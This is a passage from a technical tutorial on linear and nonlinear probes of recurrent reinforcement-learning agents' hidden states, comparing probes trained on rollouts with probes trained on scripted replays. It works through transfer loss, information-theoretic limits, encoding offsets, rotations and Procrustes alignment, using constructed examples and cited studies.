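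Hewitt and Liang use random labels for a different purpose, to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels on new sentences only by recognising the word and recalling its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For identifying parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added almost nothing to accuracy on the real task but let the probe memorise far more, which is one reason to start with linear probes.

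Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted this control to sequences. Earlier states in a chain of reasoning led to a correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how far along the chain a state was. They shuffled the real labels among states at the same position in different chains, which preserved only the success rate at each position. The average AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.552 in one model. They also tested the control probes on other tasks, as they had with the real probes, and the controls scored 0.518. So position in the chain explains little of either result. An experimenter who pools several time steps from the corridor could use the same control.

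Finally, an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much a probe can recover when the network has learned nothing. The experimenter should feed it the sequences from the trained agent's rollouts and the scripted walks. If it chose its own actions, it would take different paths, and the comparison would again mix a difference in the network with a difference in the inputs. A probe on a random recurrent network may beat chance, because the network can retain traces of past inputs. In the 3D maze study, though, even a four-layer probe on an untrained recurrent model did only slightly better than the 80.8% accuracy of a constant guess. If the untrained network produces the same four accuracies as the trained agent, the inputs and the architecture are enough to explain them.

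*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) fitted linear probes to the features of agents that had trained for 50 million frames. The probes did poorly compared with the baselines, though the study treats this result as preliminary.

### Four accuracies and a pooled probe

For each fold, the experimenter now trains one probe on rollouts and another on replays, and tests both on the held-out episodes of each condition. Averaging over the folds gives:

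- A(on→on), trained and tested on rollouts
- A(on→rep), trained on rollouts and tested on replays
- A(rep→rep), trained and tested on replays
- A(rep→on), trained on replays and tested on rollouts

The accuracy that a probe reaches in the condition it was trained on serves as the ceiling for that condition. The transfer loss from condition a to condition b is the ceiling in b minus the accuracy of the transferred probe:

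transfer loss (a→b) = A(b→b) − A(a→b)

Both terms refer to the same test episodes, so a replay that is harder to decode for every probe does not by itself produce a transfer loss. Kaplan and colleagues similarly treat the best accuracy within either context as a "soft ceiling" for transfer. The ceiling used here is specific to the test condition, which makes it possible to split the original drop in two:

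A(on→on) − A(on→rep) = [A(on→on) − A(rep→rep)] + [A(rep→rep) − A(on→rep)]

The left-hand side is the drop that first raised the question, which was 47 points in the corridor. On the right-hand side, the first bracket is the difference between the two ceilings and the second is the transfer loss. A probe trained on rollouts gives only the left-hand side, so splitting the drop into these two parts requires at least A(rep→rep) as well. A(rep→on) helps to explain the parts.

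The experimenter also trains a pooled probe on equal numbers of rollouts and replays, keeping the total the same as for the other probes, and tests it on each condition separately. If it reaches both ceilings, one set of weights and one threshold are good enough for both conditions. This can be true even if neither original probe transfers.

Each accuracy needs a confidence interval, which the experimenter can estimate by resampling whole episodes. The experimenter draws test episodes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recomputes all four accuracies and both transfer losses. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each quantity gives its interval. For a transfer loss, both probes have to be scored on the same draw, because an episode that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Each replay should be drawn together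 with the rollout it was made from.

Resampling individual time steps would make the intervals far too narrow, because neighbouring steps contain almost the same information. If the experimenter probed 20 steps in each of 1,000 walks and treated them as 20,000 independent cases, the margin of error around 50% would shrink from about 3 percentage points to 0.7.

Resampling only the test episodes keeps the fitted probes fixed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from fitting them. To include it, the experimenter can also resample the training episodes within each fold and refit the probes each time. Either way, the interval applies to one trained agent. A claim about a training method requires several agents trained from different random seeds.

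### Three constructed cases

The table shows made-up values of the four accuracies for three hypothetical agents, each with a single cause for the drop. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Constructed case | A(on→on) | A(on→rep) | A(rep→rep) | A(rep→on) | Transfer loss, on→rep | Transfer loss, rep→on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened signal | 93% | 69% | 69% | 93% | 0 points | 0 points |
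| Encoding rotated by 60 degrees | 93% | 77% | 93% | 77% | 16 points | 16 points |
| On-policy correlate | 98% | 51% | 69% | 69% | 18 points | 29 points |

If the signal is weaker during the replay, the network still encodes the cue along the same direction, but the states for left and right lie closer together relative to the noise. No linear probe can then score above 69% on the replay, even one trained on it. The replay-trained probe scores 93% on the rollouts because it has learned the right direction and the signal is stronger there. In van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's simulations, classifiers also transferred better from noisy data to clean data than from clean to noisy, even when the underlying patterns were identical.

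With a rotated encoding, both ceilings stay at 93%. A linear probe can recover the cue equally well in either condition, but it needs different weights in each, so each probe's accuracy drops 16 points when tested on the other condition.

The on-policy correlate is sideways position, as in the corridor example, and the rollout-trained probe depends on it so heavily that its accuracy falls to chance on the scripted walks. The replay-trained probe can't use position, so it relies on a weak memory of the cue and is 69% accurate in both conditions. The memory was equally weak in the rollouts, but position concealed this, so the difference between the ceilings, 98% against 69%, does not mean that the replay damaged the memory.

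A single accuracy can't identify the cause, because it also depends on how strong the effect is. For example, A(rep→rep) is 69% for both the weakened signal and the on-policy correlate. The two cases differ in the other three accuracies, most of all in A(rep→on), which is 93% for the weakened signal and 69% for the on-policy correlate. The experiment also needs enough episodes to tell the patterns apart. With 100 test episodes, the margin of error around 69% is about 9 points, so 69% and 77% would be hard to distinguish.

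### A bound from domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers study the same problem under the name of domain adaptation: when will a classifier trained on data from one source work on data from another? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on its error. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

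The experimenter trains the probe h in the source condition S and tests it in the target condition T. The error rate ε is 1 minus the accuracy. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single probe can achieve. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of probes, between how often the two probes disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target.

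To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint classifier. Whenever h is wrong in the target, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target. By the definition of d(S, T), this disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than the rate in the source. Whenever h and h* disagree in the source, one of them is wrong, so the source disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

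The pooled probe's error on rollouts plus its error on replays is an estimate of λ. Apart from sampling error, this estimate cannot be lower than λ, which is the minimum over all linear probes, but it may be higher because the usual fitting methods do not minimise the error rate directly. In the weakened-signal case, a pooled probe would score 93% on the rollouts and 69% on the replays, for a combined error of 38%. In the rotated case, its direction would lie halfway between the two encodings, and it would score about 90% in each condition, for a combined error of about 20%.

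So λ is nearly twice as large in the case with no transfer loss. It includes errors that even a probe trained in the same condition would make, so it cannot show whether the two conditions share an encoding. Comparing the pooled probe with the ceilings is more informative. The pooled probe matches the ceilings when the signal is weakened, and falls about 3 points short in each condition when the encoding is rotated.

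A pooled probe can reach both ceilings even if the two conditions encode the state differently. Suppose the left and right states lie five standard deviations on either side of the boundary, but along perpendicular directions in the two conditions. A probe trained in one condition would be at chance in the other, but a pooled probe could combine the two directions and be right more than 99.9% of the time, so λ would be close to zero.

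The divergence term has a different weakness in that it is sensitive to any difference between the conditions, even one unrelated to the cue. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a simpler version of the divergence by training a classifier to tell source examples from target examples. If a linear classifier can do this perfectly, d(S, T) reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error of 100% or more. A single unit that is always slightly more active during replays would be enough to cause this, even if the cue probe gave that unit no weight and transferred perfectly.

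With realistic amounts of data, the sampling term alone can make the bound useless. For a linear probe on 512 units and 1,000 independent states from each condition, the term is about 11 at 95% confidence, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound still helps explain why high accuracy on rollouts guarantees so little about replays, but it does not distinguish a lost memory from a changed encoding or a correlate. An experimenter with labels for both conditions can measure the target error directly instead.

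### When several causes combine

Real agents are unlikely to match one row of the table exactly, because an unfamiliar path can both weaken a memory and change its encoding, and the agent's habits may have inflated the accuracy on rollouts from the start.

In another constructed case, suppose the replay weakens the signal by a third and rotates the encoding by 60 degrees. The four accuracies, in the order of the table, would be 93%, 69%, 84% and 77%. The first two match those for the purely weakened signal, so an experimenter with only a rollout-trained probe could not distinguish the two cases. With the replay ceiling, the experimenter can split the 24-point drop into 9 points from the lower ceiling and 15 points of transfer loss.

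In a mixed case, it makes sense to look for correlates first, because they can distort both the rollout ceiling and the probe trained on rollouts. If the observation probe predicts the cue in the rollouts, the experimenter can select rollouts with equal numbers of walks on each side for each cue, so that it no longer does, and recompute all four accuracies. This may require a lot of data. If only 2% of walks are on the side opposite the cue, 1,000 balanced rollouts require 25,000 in total. In the constructed correlate case, all four accuracies would then be about 69%.

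If a drop remains, the experimenter should next compare the two ceilings. A lower replay ceiling suggests that information has been lost, although a linear probe could also miss information that the network now encodes nonlinearly. The experimenter should therefore check whether more training data or a more flexible probe raises the replay ceiling before trying to explain the transfer loss.

It makes sense to test the encoding only after that, starting with the simplest change. If the transferred probe matches the replay-trained probe's AUROC but has lower accuracy, the ranking of left and right trials is preserved and the threshold is in the wrong place. Refitting b alone should then remove the transfer loss. If it does not, the experimenter can rescale each unit separately in the two conditions, and finally compare the directions of the two probes.

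## Testing whether the replay lost information

When the replay ceiling is below the rollout ceiling, the hidden state in the replay may contain nothing about the cue, contain it more weakly, or contain it in full but in a form this probe cannot read. The lower ceiling therefore does not prove that the replay damaged the agent's memory of the cue. Held-out accuracy reliably above chance rules out the first possibility, but all three remain possible if accuracy is at chance.

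### What the inputs allow

A network can only remember what it received. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. Let C be the cue and X_t everything that went into the network up to step t: the initial hidden state, the observations and the previous actions. The mutual information I(C; X_t) is the number of bits by which knowing X_t reduces uncertainty about C, at most one bit for a left-right cue. The inequality is

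I(C; h_t) ≤ I(C; X_t)

To prove it, write the information that X_t and h_t jointly carry about the cue in two ways:

I(C; X_t) + I(C; h_t | X_t) = I(C; h_t) + I(C; X_t | h_t)

The network computes h_t from X_t, so h_t adds no information about the cue once X_t is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, which gives the inequality. Random noise inside the network does not change this, as long as the noise is unrelated to the cue.

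A probe's accuracy sets a lower limit on the information in the hidden state. If left and right cues are equally common and the probe is right with probability p, the hidden state holds at least 1 − H(p) bits about the cue, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). This limit is about 0.1 bits at 69% accuracy and about 0.6 bits at 93%. The true amount lies between this limit and the amount the inputs supplied.

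### Computing what an ideal observer could recover

The upper limit is easier to use when expressed as an accuracy. An ideal observer sees every input, works out the probability of each cue and guesses the more probable one. On average, no probe on h_t can be more accurate than this observer.

In the constructed corridor, the first observation shows the cue, so the ideal observer scores 100% in both conditions, and missing information in the inputs cannot explain a low replay ceiling. If the replay starts after the cue, the ideal observer's score drops to 50% on the scripted walks. The same cut in the agent's own recordings would leave the score at 98% or more, because the side of the corridor the agent walks on still reveals the cue.

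Inputs can also differ in quality. Suppose, in a constructed variant, that each glimpse of the sign shows the correct side only 80% of the time, and that rollouts contain three glimpses while scripted walks contain one. The ideal observer follows the majority and scores 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90% on rollouts, against 80% on scripted walks. The replay ceiling would be about 10 points lower even for an agent with a perfect memory.

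For more complicated tasks, the experimenter can compute the belief, which gives each state s a probability b(s). Lambrechts and colleagues use the standard update. After action a and new observation o′,

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where T gives the probability of moving from s to s′, O gives the probability of the observation in s′, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If each state includes the cue, adding up b over all "left" states gives the probability of "left". When there are too many states to list, a particle filter approximates the belief with a large sample of possible states. It moves each one with the recorded action, weights it by how well it predicts the observation, and resamples.

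The starting belief, T and O must describe the process that generated the replays. If the script breaks the rules of the maze, a filter built on those rules no longer gives the upper limit. If the recordings have no known model, as with video of human players, the experimenter can train a strong decoder on the complete input sequences, but the ideal observer might still do better.

### A weaker signal on the same axis

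In the weakened-signal case, left and right states cluster around +m and −m on a single axis, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The constructed values are m = 1.5 in rollouts and m = 0.5 in replays. A probe that reads this axis with its threshold at zero labels a left trial correctly when m + z > 0, where z is the noise along the axis. This happens with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and the probability is the same for right trials by symmetry. The probe's accuracy is therefore Φ(1.5) = 93% on rollouts and Φ(0.5) = 69% on replays.

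With enough data, both training sets lead to this probe. Logistic regression would put a weight of 2m on the axis, which is 3 for rollouts and 1 for replays, but this difference in scale doesn't change the sign of any score. Accuracy then depends only on the recordings used for testing, so both transfer losses are zero.

If the replay erases the cue completely, m is 0 and every probe scores 50% on replays. Replays then contain no cue for a probe to learn, so the weights of a probe trained on them point in a random direction, and A(rep→on) also averages 50%.

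Limited data blur this distinction. Suppose the network has 512 units and the probe's weights are the difference between the average left state and the average right state. With n training examples, sampling error tilts the weights away from the true axis by an angle whose cosine is about m / √(m² + 512/n), with m taken from the training condition. The accuracy is Φ of this cosine times the m of the test condition. The constructed results are:

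| Cue signal m in replay | Training examples | A(on→on) | A(on→rep) | A(rep→rep) | A(rep→on) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unlimited | 93% | 69% | 69% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 93% | 69% | 68% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 91% | 67% | 61% | 80% |
| 0 | 10,000 | 93% | 50% | 50% | 50% on average |

With 1,000 examples, the rollout-trained probe scores 67% on replays, while the replay-trained probe scores 61%. A replay ceiling is too low if a transferred probe scores above it, because the replay-trained probe could have matched that score with enough data. Transfer from replays to rollouts shows a loss of 11 points, although the two conditions encode the cue along the same axis.

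Because m is measured in units of noise, a smaller m can mean that the left and right means moved closer together or that the noise grew. Projecting both sets of states onto the rollout probe's weights and comparing the means and standard deviations shows which happened.

### Tests for a low replay ceiling

After fitting a probe on the replays, the experimenter should refit it on a quarter, a half and all of the training episodes. If accuracy still rises from half to all of the episodes, the experimenter needs more data to estimate the ceiling before concluding much about memory from it.

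The next step is a nonlinear probe. Suppose, in another constructed case, that the network stores which side of the corridor the agent is on and whether that is the cued side. Together these determine the cue, but on the scripted walks neither predicts it alone, so logistic regression would give both a weight of about zero and score at chance. A small neural network could recover the cue perfectly. *ELMUR* (2025) used nonlinear probes, with three layers and a hidden size of 512, to read the colour of a cube from an agent's external memory. It kept only successful episodes, which favours episodes where the memory worked. Replays can't be filtered this way because the agent does not control the outcome.

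The experimenter should also restore the recorded initial state and lengthen the replayed history, in case the replay began from the wrong state or too late. Trained networks may recover from a bad start without these corrections. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, disturbed the hidden states of trained agents in mazes and video games. The states soon returned to their usual cycle, whereas small disturbances grew in networks with random weights. But these agents were acting and met the same task repeatedly, so their surroundings may have helped the states recover.

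Finally, decoding the cue at every step shows when accuracy drops. If replay accuracy is 97% for seven steps and falls to 70% at the eighth, when the scripted walker first touches a wall, the experimenter can change that observation and check whether the cue can still be decoded. If accuracy drops and later recovers, and the later inputs contain no information about the cue, the network cannot have relearned it from them. The earlier states must still have carried it, perhaps in a form that the probe could not decode until later inputs changed it.

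### Memory budgets and decoded maps

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) applied several of these ideas to LSTM-based agents in simulated houses. The agents had to reach a point given by its coordinates. They sensed only their own position and heading, yet reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in unfamiliar houses.

To find out how much history the agents used, the researchers reset the LSTM's state to zeros at every step and fed it only the last k observations. With k = 1, success was close to 0%. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, over which the agents travelled 89 metres on average.

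A zero state in the middle of an episode is unfamiliar to the agent, so missing information may not be the only cause of poor performance at small k. The researchers partly addressed this by training agents with a fixed memory budget. Even with 256 steps, the largest budget they could train, these agents did worse than agents with unlimited memory. This supports the claim that agents use history from more than 256 steps back, but the figure of 1,000 comes from agents that had not trained with their history cut.

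The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a map of walkable space from the agent's final memory, limited to places within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored the maps by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true walkable space divided by the total area the two cover. Maps from the trained agents' memories scored 32.5% on average, while maps from the control, an untrained network moved along the trained agent's path, scored 12.5%.

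This control is a foreign replay. Both networks received the same path, so an ideal observer could have recovered the same map from either set of inputs. The 20-point difference must therefore come from how the networks processed those inputs. The untrained network, a random LSTM, may still hold traces of the path that the map decoder could not use, so the difference does not show that it lost the information.

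Richer inputs did not guarantee a better map either. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of a decodable map in agents that also had a depth camera. They suggest that these agents had less need to build a map because sight allowed simpler solutions.

### Selective memory

Even in ordinary rollouts, agents retain only part of what an ideal observer could know. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict where an agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. The decoders made larger errors for excursions, stretches of the path that roughly formed a loop, than for the rest of the route. A foreign replay with more excursions could therefore lower the best accuracy a probe can reach on past positions, even if the memory worked as usual. Matching the number of excursions in the two conditions would remove this difference.

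Lambrechts and colleagues tested selectivity more directly. They added one or four randomly drifting variables to a T-maze, gave the agent noisy observations of them, and made them irrelevant to the reward. Their networks lost information about the irrelevant variables during training, and in a gated recurrent unit (GRU) the loss continued long after the agent had found the best policy. An experimenter who probed for an irrelevant variable might therefore find little information about it in either condition, and the replay would not be the cause.

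*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) offers a theoretical reason, arguing that the hidden state needs only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. It identifies this part with the gradient of expected future reward with respect to the state. Forgetting can also be useful. In the tasks of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, where old cues become obsolete, agents with learned forgetting, such as LSTMs, did better than those that rely on attention or a cache. If a scripted observation resembles a signal to discard the old cue, such an agent may erase the cue, as it learned to do.

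*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, makes the stronger claim that a network maintains information about its own actions only when that information helps it predict. Ye trained small GRU-based networks to predict artificial signals and to report whether they were currently acting. In one group, the network's own output changed the signal, while in the other, random noise with similar statistics replaced that output. After training, the first group kept 94.9% accuracy and the second fell to 53.9%.

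The evidence is too weak for this conclusion. Nearly all results come from one random seed, the first version contained errors that Ye later corrected, and the networks were not reinforcement-learning agents. The weights were also frozen during the final test. A training signal acts only by changing weights, so removing it then cannot itself make a memory fade. The experiment also compares two separately trained networks, so it does not show what happens when one network moves from acting to replay.

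The preprint is still useful as a warning about nonlinear probes. When Ye looked for traces of recent action, a linear probe found 12.3% of cases and a nonlinear one found 1.4%. The nonlinear probe probably failed to train, since it did worse than the linear one despite being more flexible, and Ye reports that it mostly predicted the most common class. Ye instead takes the result as a sign that the information was absent.

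### The same network under other policies

Lambrechts and colleagues also measured how close a network can come to the ideal observer. In their T-maze with a 50-cell corridor and no randomness, an ideal observer always knows which of 102 possible states it is in. The best policy visits these states equally often, so the observer's belief contains log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate a lower limit on the mutual information between the agents' hidden states and these beliefs. The estimate reached about 6.5 bits for the best agents, so their hidden states retained nearly all the information in the belief. No agent with an estimate below 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

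They then tested whether this depends on the agent's own behaviour by replacing 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of a GRU agent's actions with random ones and repeating the measurement. At 100%, the agent's outputs no longer affect what it observes, so the recording is equivalent to a foreign replay of a random walker, with the correct previous actions as input. Mutual information increased over training at every level, even 100%, but was lower with more random actions.

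The result suggests that much of a trained memory can survive when the agent loses control of its actions, at least in small environments. The researchers credit this partly to training, in which 20% of the actions were exploratory. The decline is harder to interpret because random behaviour also changes how often the agent visits each state, which changes the maximum possible information. Dividing each measurement by the information in the belief under the same policy would help distinguish a poorer memory from a change in the amount of information available to remember. The researchers also estimated each condition separately and did not test whether a decoder trained in one condition works in another.

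### Testing memory through behaviour

An agent's own action layer can serve as another probe. In the corridor, the experimenter can continue the scripted walk to the junction and see which turn the network selects. If it selects the cued side in 95% of the walks, the cue must have survived in the hidden state, even if the linear probe scored poorly halfway down the corridor. A wrong turn is weaker evidence that the cue was lost, because the action layer, like the linear probe, may fail to read a cue that is still in the hidden state.

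Transplanting a memory tests the same thing in a more familiar setting. Wijmans and colleagues gave an agent's final memory to a second agent, which they had trained to start with such memories and then sent along the same route. They scored each path by its efficiency relative to the shortest route, counting failures as zero. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. An agent trained to start with an empty memory scored about 13 points less than the second agent, and this gap is a better estimate of what the memory contributed than the gap between the first two agents. A memory taken from an untrained network moved along the trained agent's path was no better than an empty one.

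*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) both decoded and transplanted the compact summary that an agent carries from one attempt at a task to the next. A linear readout recovered the hidden variables well. When the researchers replaced the summary with one from another task, the agent behaved as if it were in that task, so it was using the summary.

Conrad and colleagues transplanted the recurrent state from an interrupted drone flight into the matched uninterrupted flight, leaving the drone's position and current observation unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6%, so the interruption had changed the memory in a way that affected behaviour. But resetting the memory when the agent regained control made collisions more frequent, which suggests that the altered state still held useful information. The researchers recommend using nonlinear probes to clarify how much information remains.

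## Testing whether the encoding changed direction or offset

If both ceilings are 93% but the transferred probe scores only 77%, the replay has kept the cue but changed how the network encodes it. The encoding may have shifted by a constant, changed scale, changed direction or reversed sign.

The constructed examples reuse the rollouts from the weakened-signal case. The cue means are at ±1.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the probe's accuracy is Φ(1.5) = 93%. The difference between a random left score and a random right score has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.98.

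### Offset and scale

Suppose the replay adds 1.5 to every score, so the means become 3 for left and 0 for right. The probe labels Φ(3) = 99.9% of left trials correctly but only Φ(0) = 50% of right trials, for an average accuracy of 75%. The AUROC is still 0.98, because adding the same amount to every score does not change their order. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1.5 restores the accuracy to 93%.

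For an offset of δ along the probe's axis, the accuracy is

½ [Φ(1.5 + δ) + Φ(1.5 − δ)]

When the cues are balanced, an offset alone cannot push the probe's accuracy below 50%, because a very large offset makes the probe give the same answer on every trial, which is right half the time. An offset perpendicular to the probe's weights does not change its answers.

Rescaling often looks like an offset because it can lower accuracy while leaving the AUROC unchanged. Suppose the cue means in the rollouts are 4.5 and 1.5, so the threshold is 3. If the replay halves every activation, the means fall to 2.25 and 0.75, and nearly all scores are below 3. Accuracy falls to 53%, although the AUROC is still 0.98. With a threshold of zero, halving the activations would not change the sign of any score, so accuracy would stay the same.

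When a probe predicts a continuous variable, a change in the scale of the features can make its error very large. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, trained linear probes on the features of an image model to predict where people and animals stood in drawn scenes. They then tested the probes on scenes drawn in another style, after centring the features of each style separately. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean, fell as low as −58.8 across styles because the features differed in scale. When the researchers used half of the scenes in the new style to rescale the probe's output, R² rose to 0.16 for transfer in one direction between the styles and 0.31 in the other, which still left much of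 the loss.

Units can also change scale by different amounts, which changes the best direction for a probe. If two units encode the cue equally well and the signal and noise in one both grow fivefold, the old probe gives that unit too much weight. The probe's accuracy falls from 93% to 89%, and changing the threshold can't restore it.

### Rotation and sign reversal

Now suppose the replay encodes the cue along a direction at an angle θ to the old one. Let w be the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, and u a vector of length 1 along the new cue axis. A left state is 1.5u plus noise, so its score is

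w · h = 1.5 (w · u) + z = 1.5 cos θ + z

where z is the noise along w, with standard deviation 1. The score is positive with probability Φ(1.5 cos θ), and by symmetry right trials have the same accuracy. The pooled probe lies at an angle of θ/2 to each axis, so it scores Φ(1.5 cos(θ/2)) in both conditions.

| Rotation | Accuracy of transferred probe | AUROC of transferred probe | Accuracy of pooled probe |
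|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 93% | 0.98 | 93% |
| 30° | 90% | 0.97 | 93% |
| 60° | 77% | 0.86 | 90% |
| 90° | 50% | 0.50 | 86% |
| 120° | 23% | 0.14 | 77% |
| 180° | 7% | 0.02 | 50% |

Unlike an offset, a rotation lowers the AUROC as well as the accuracy, and the errors are split equally between the two cues. Small rotations are easy to miss, since a 30-degree rotation causes a drop of only 3 points.

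Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, prove a more general version of this formula. They consider a probe that learns to distinguish squares from circles on red objects and then classifies blue ones. Its error rate is approximately

Φ(−‖u_blue‖ α / 2σ)

where u_blue is the difference between the mean states for blue squares and blue circles, α is the cosine of the angle between the shape directions for red and blue objects, and σ is the noise along the probe. In the corridor, half the distance between the cue means is 1.5 and σ is 1, which gives the formula above. The proof centres the blue objects first, so it leaves out any offset. In a network trained on artificial data, the formula closely matched the measured errors.

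Because the formula includes σ, a change in the noise can also reduce transfer accuracy. A fitted probe's weights partly cancel noise that several units share, so they depend on how the noise is correlated as well as on the cue means. Suppose the means differ by 3 in the first of two units and not at all in the second, and the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.8 in rollouts and −0.8 in replays. The best weights are (1, −0.8) in rollouts and (1, 0.8) in replays, 77 degrees apart. The cue means are the same in rollouts and replays, and both ceilings are above 99%, but transfer accuracy is 81%.

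*Activity Subspaces in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Distinguish States of the World* reports a similar result in the brain. The best decoding directions during trials were nearly perpendicular to those between trials, while the average activity patterns were more closely aligned. An experimenter should therefore compare the differences between cue means as well as the probe weights.

A sign reversal is a 180-degree rotation along the cue axis. The probe's accuracy falls to 7%, and reversing its weights restores it to 93%. Working memory research offers a possible example. In a 2-back task, people see a series of items and judge whether each matches the one two places earlier, so they must remember some items they don't need for the next comparison. Brain recordings suggest that people store these items in a "flipped" format, opposite to that of the items they need immediately. Wan, Menendez and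 Postle (2022), in *Priority-based transformations of stimulus representation in visual working memory*, trained LSTM networks on the same task to look for independent evidence of this change. In language models, the direction that separates true from false statements can also reverse during a conversation.

But the evidence from people is mixed. *Investigating the Roles of the Visual and Parietal Cortex* did not find the reversal it predicted for one part of the task. It also cites a brain-recording dataset in which the format changed but decoding did not fall below chance, so a decoder that combines many directions may miss a reversal along some of them.

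### From a new threshold to a new probe

The experimenter can find out which change occurred by adjusting the transferred probe in stages, allowing more freedom each time. They fit each adjustment on the training folds and score it on held-out replays. The table gives constructed accuracies, assuming that many units share the cue in the rotation and reversal cases. From the third accuracy column onwards, each step includes the ones before it.

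| Change in the replay | Old probe | New threshold only | Recentred | Rescaled | Rotated | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset of 1.5 | 75% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| All activations halved, threshold at 3 | 53% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| One of two units five times as active | 89% | 89% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 77% | 77% | 77% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
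| Sign reversal | 7% | 50% | 7% | 7% | 93% | 93% |

Refitting the threshold changes only b and requires cue labels from the replays. Recentring subtracts each condition's mean hidden state μ and needs no labels. For a fixed linear probe, it also amounts to a new threshold, because

w · (h − μ) + b = w · h + (b − w · μ)

Recentring works only if both conditions contain the same proportion of each cue. If 80% of the replays have a left cue, their mean lies 0.9 towards the left, so subtracting it would create an offset. A probe that had transferred perfectly would then drop from 93% to 78% accuracy on those replays.

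Rescaling divides each unit by its standard deviation within each condition. It also needs no labels, but it can change the probe's direction because it scales each unit by its own factor.

Researchers who build brain-computer interfaces follow a similar sequence when they adapt a decoder from one user to another. *Rotation-based metric on the Riemannian manifold of SPD matrices* describes a method that recentres, scales and then rotates the data. Only the rotation requires labels. The method works on covariance matrices, which record how the signals vary together, rather than on the signals themselves. According to *Harmonizing and aligning M/EEG datasets with covariance-based techniques*, researchers usually apply only the recentring step.

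### Fitting a rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best maps one set of points onto another. The experimenter first needs matching points, such as the average hidden state at each combination of time step and sideways position. Let each row of H_rep hold one of these averages from the replays, and the same row of H_on hold the matching average from the rollouts, with both sets already centred. The task is to minimise

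‖H_rep R − H_on‖²

over all orthogonal matrices R, which can rotate and reflect the points but not stretch them. Because R preserves lengths, this is the same as maximising the trace of Rᵀ H_repᵀ H_on, the sum of its diagonal entries. The singular value decomposition writes H_repᵀ H_on as U S Vᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers s_i. The trace then equals Σ s_i z_ii, where z_ii are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix VᵀRᵀU. No entry of an orthogonal matrix can exceed 1, so the sum is largest when this matrix is the identity, which gives

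R = U Vᵀ

The experimenter multiplies each held-out replay state by R and applies the old probe.

An alignment this flexible can create false agreement. A rotation of 512 units has 130,816 free parameters, whereas a refitted probe has 513. A rotation fitted to the mean states for left and right will always map one cue axis exactly onto the other, even if the axis in the replay is pure noise. With 100 replays that contain no trace of the cue, the aligned probe would score about 99% on those replays and 50% on new ones.

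Testing on separate episodes exposes this error. But if the cue is present in the replay, a rotation fitted to the cue means will also succeed on new episodes, because fitting it identifies the new cue axis. It then provides no more information than refitting the probe. To test whether the encoding as a whole has rotated, the experimenter has to fit R to other labels, such as time step and position, with equal numbers of left and right cues in every average. Reducing the states to their ten main directions of variation first would cut the rotation to 45 parameters.

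If the old cue probe then works on held-out replays, the cue has rotated together with the other variables. *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry* describes a similar pattern in the cerebellum, where cells rotate activity from the cortex differently in different contexts but preserve its internal arrangement. If only a refitted probe works, the cue may have moved relative to the other variables. But the averages determine R only in the directions along which they vary, so if the cue axis lies mostly outside those directions, a failed alignment is only weak evidence that the cue moved separately.

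### Angles between subspaces

Comparing two probes for a left-right cue requires only the angle between their directions. A probe for position in the corridor needs at least two directions, one for distance along it and one for distance across it. All weighted sums of these directions form a subspace, and principal angles measure how far apart two such subspaces are.

Let the columns of Q_on be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace in the rollouts, and let the columns of Q_rep do the same for the replays. The singular values of Q_onᵀ Q_rep are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains when the new direction in each subspace must be perpendicular to those already chosen there. Two planes that share a line but are otherwise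 perpendicular have principal angles of 0 and 90 degrees.

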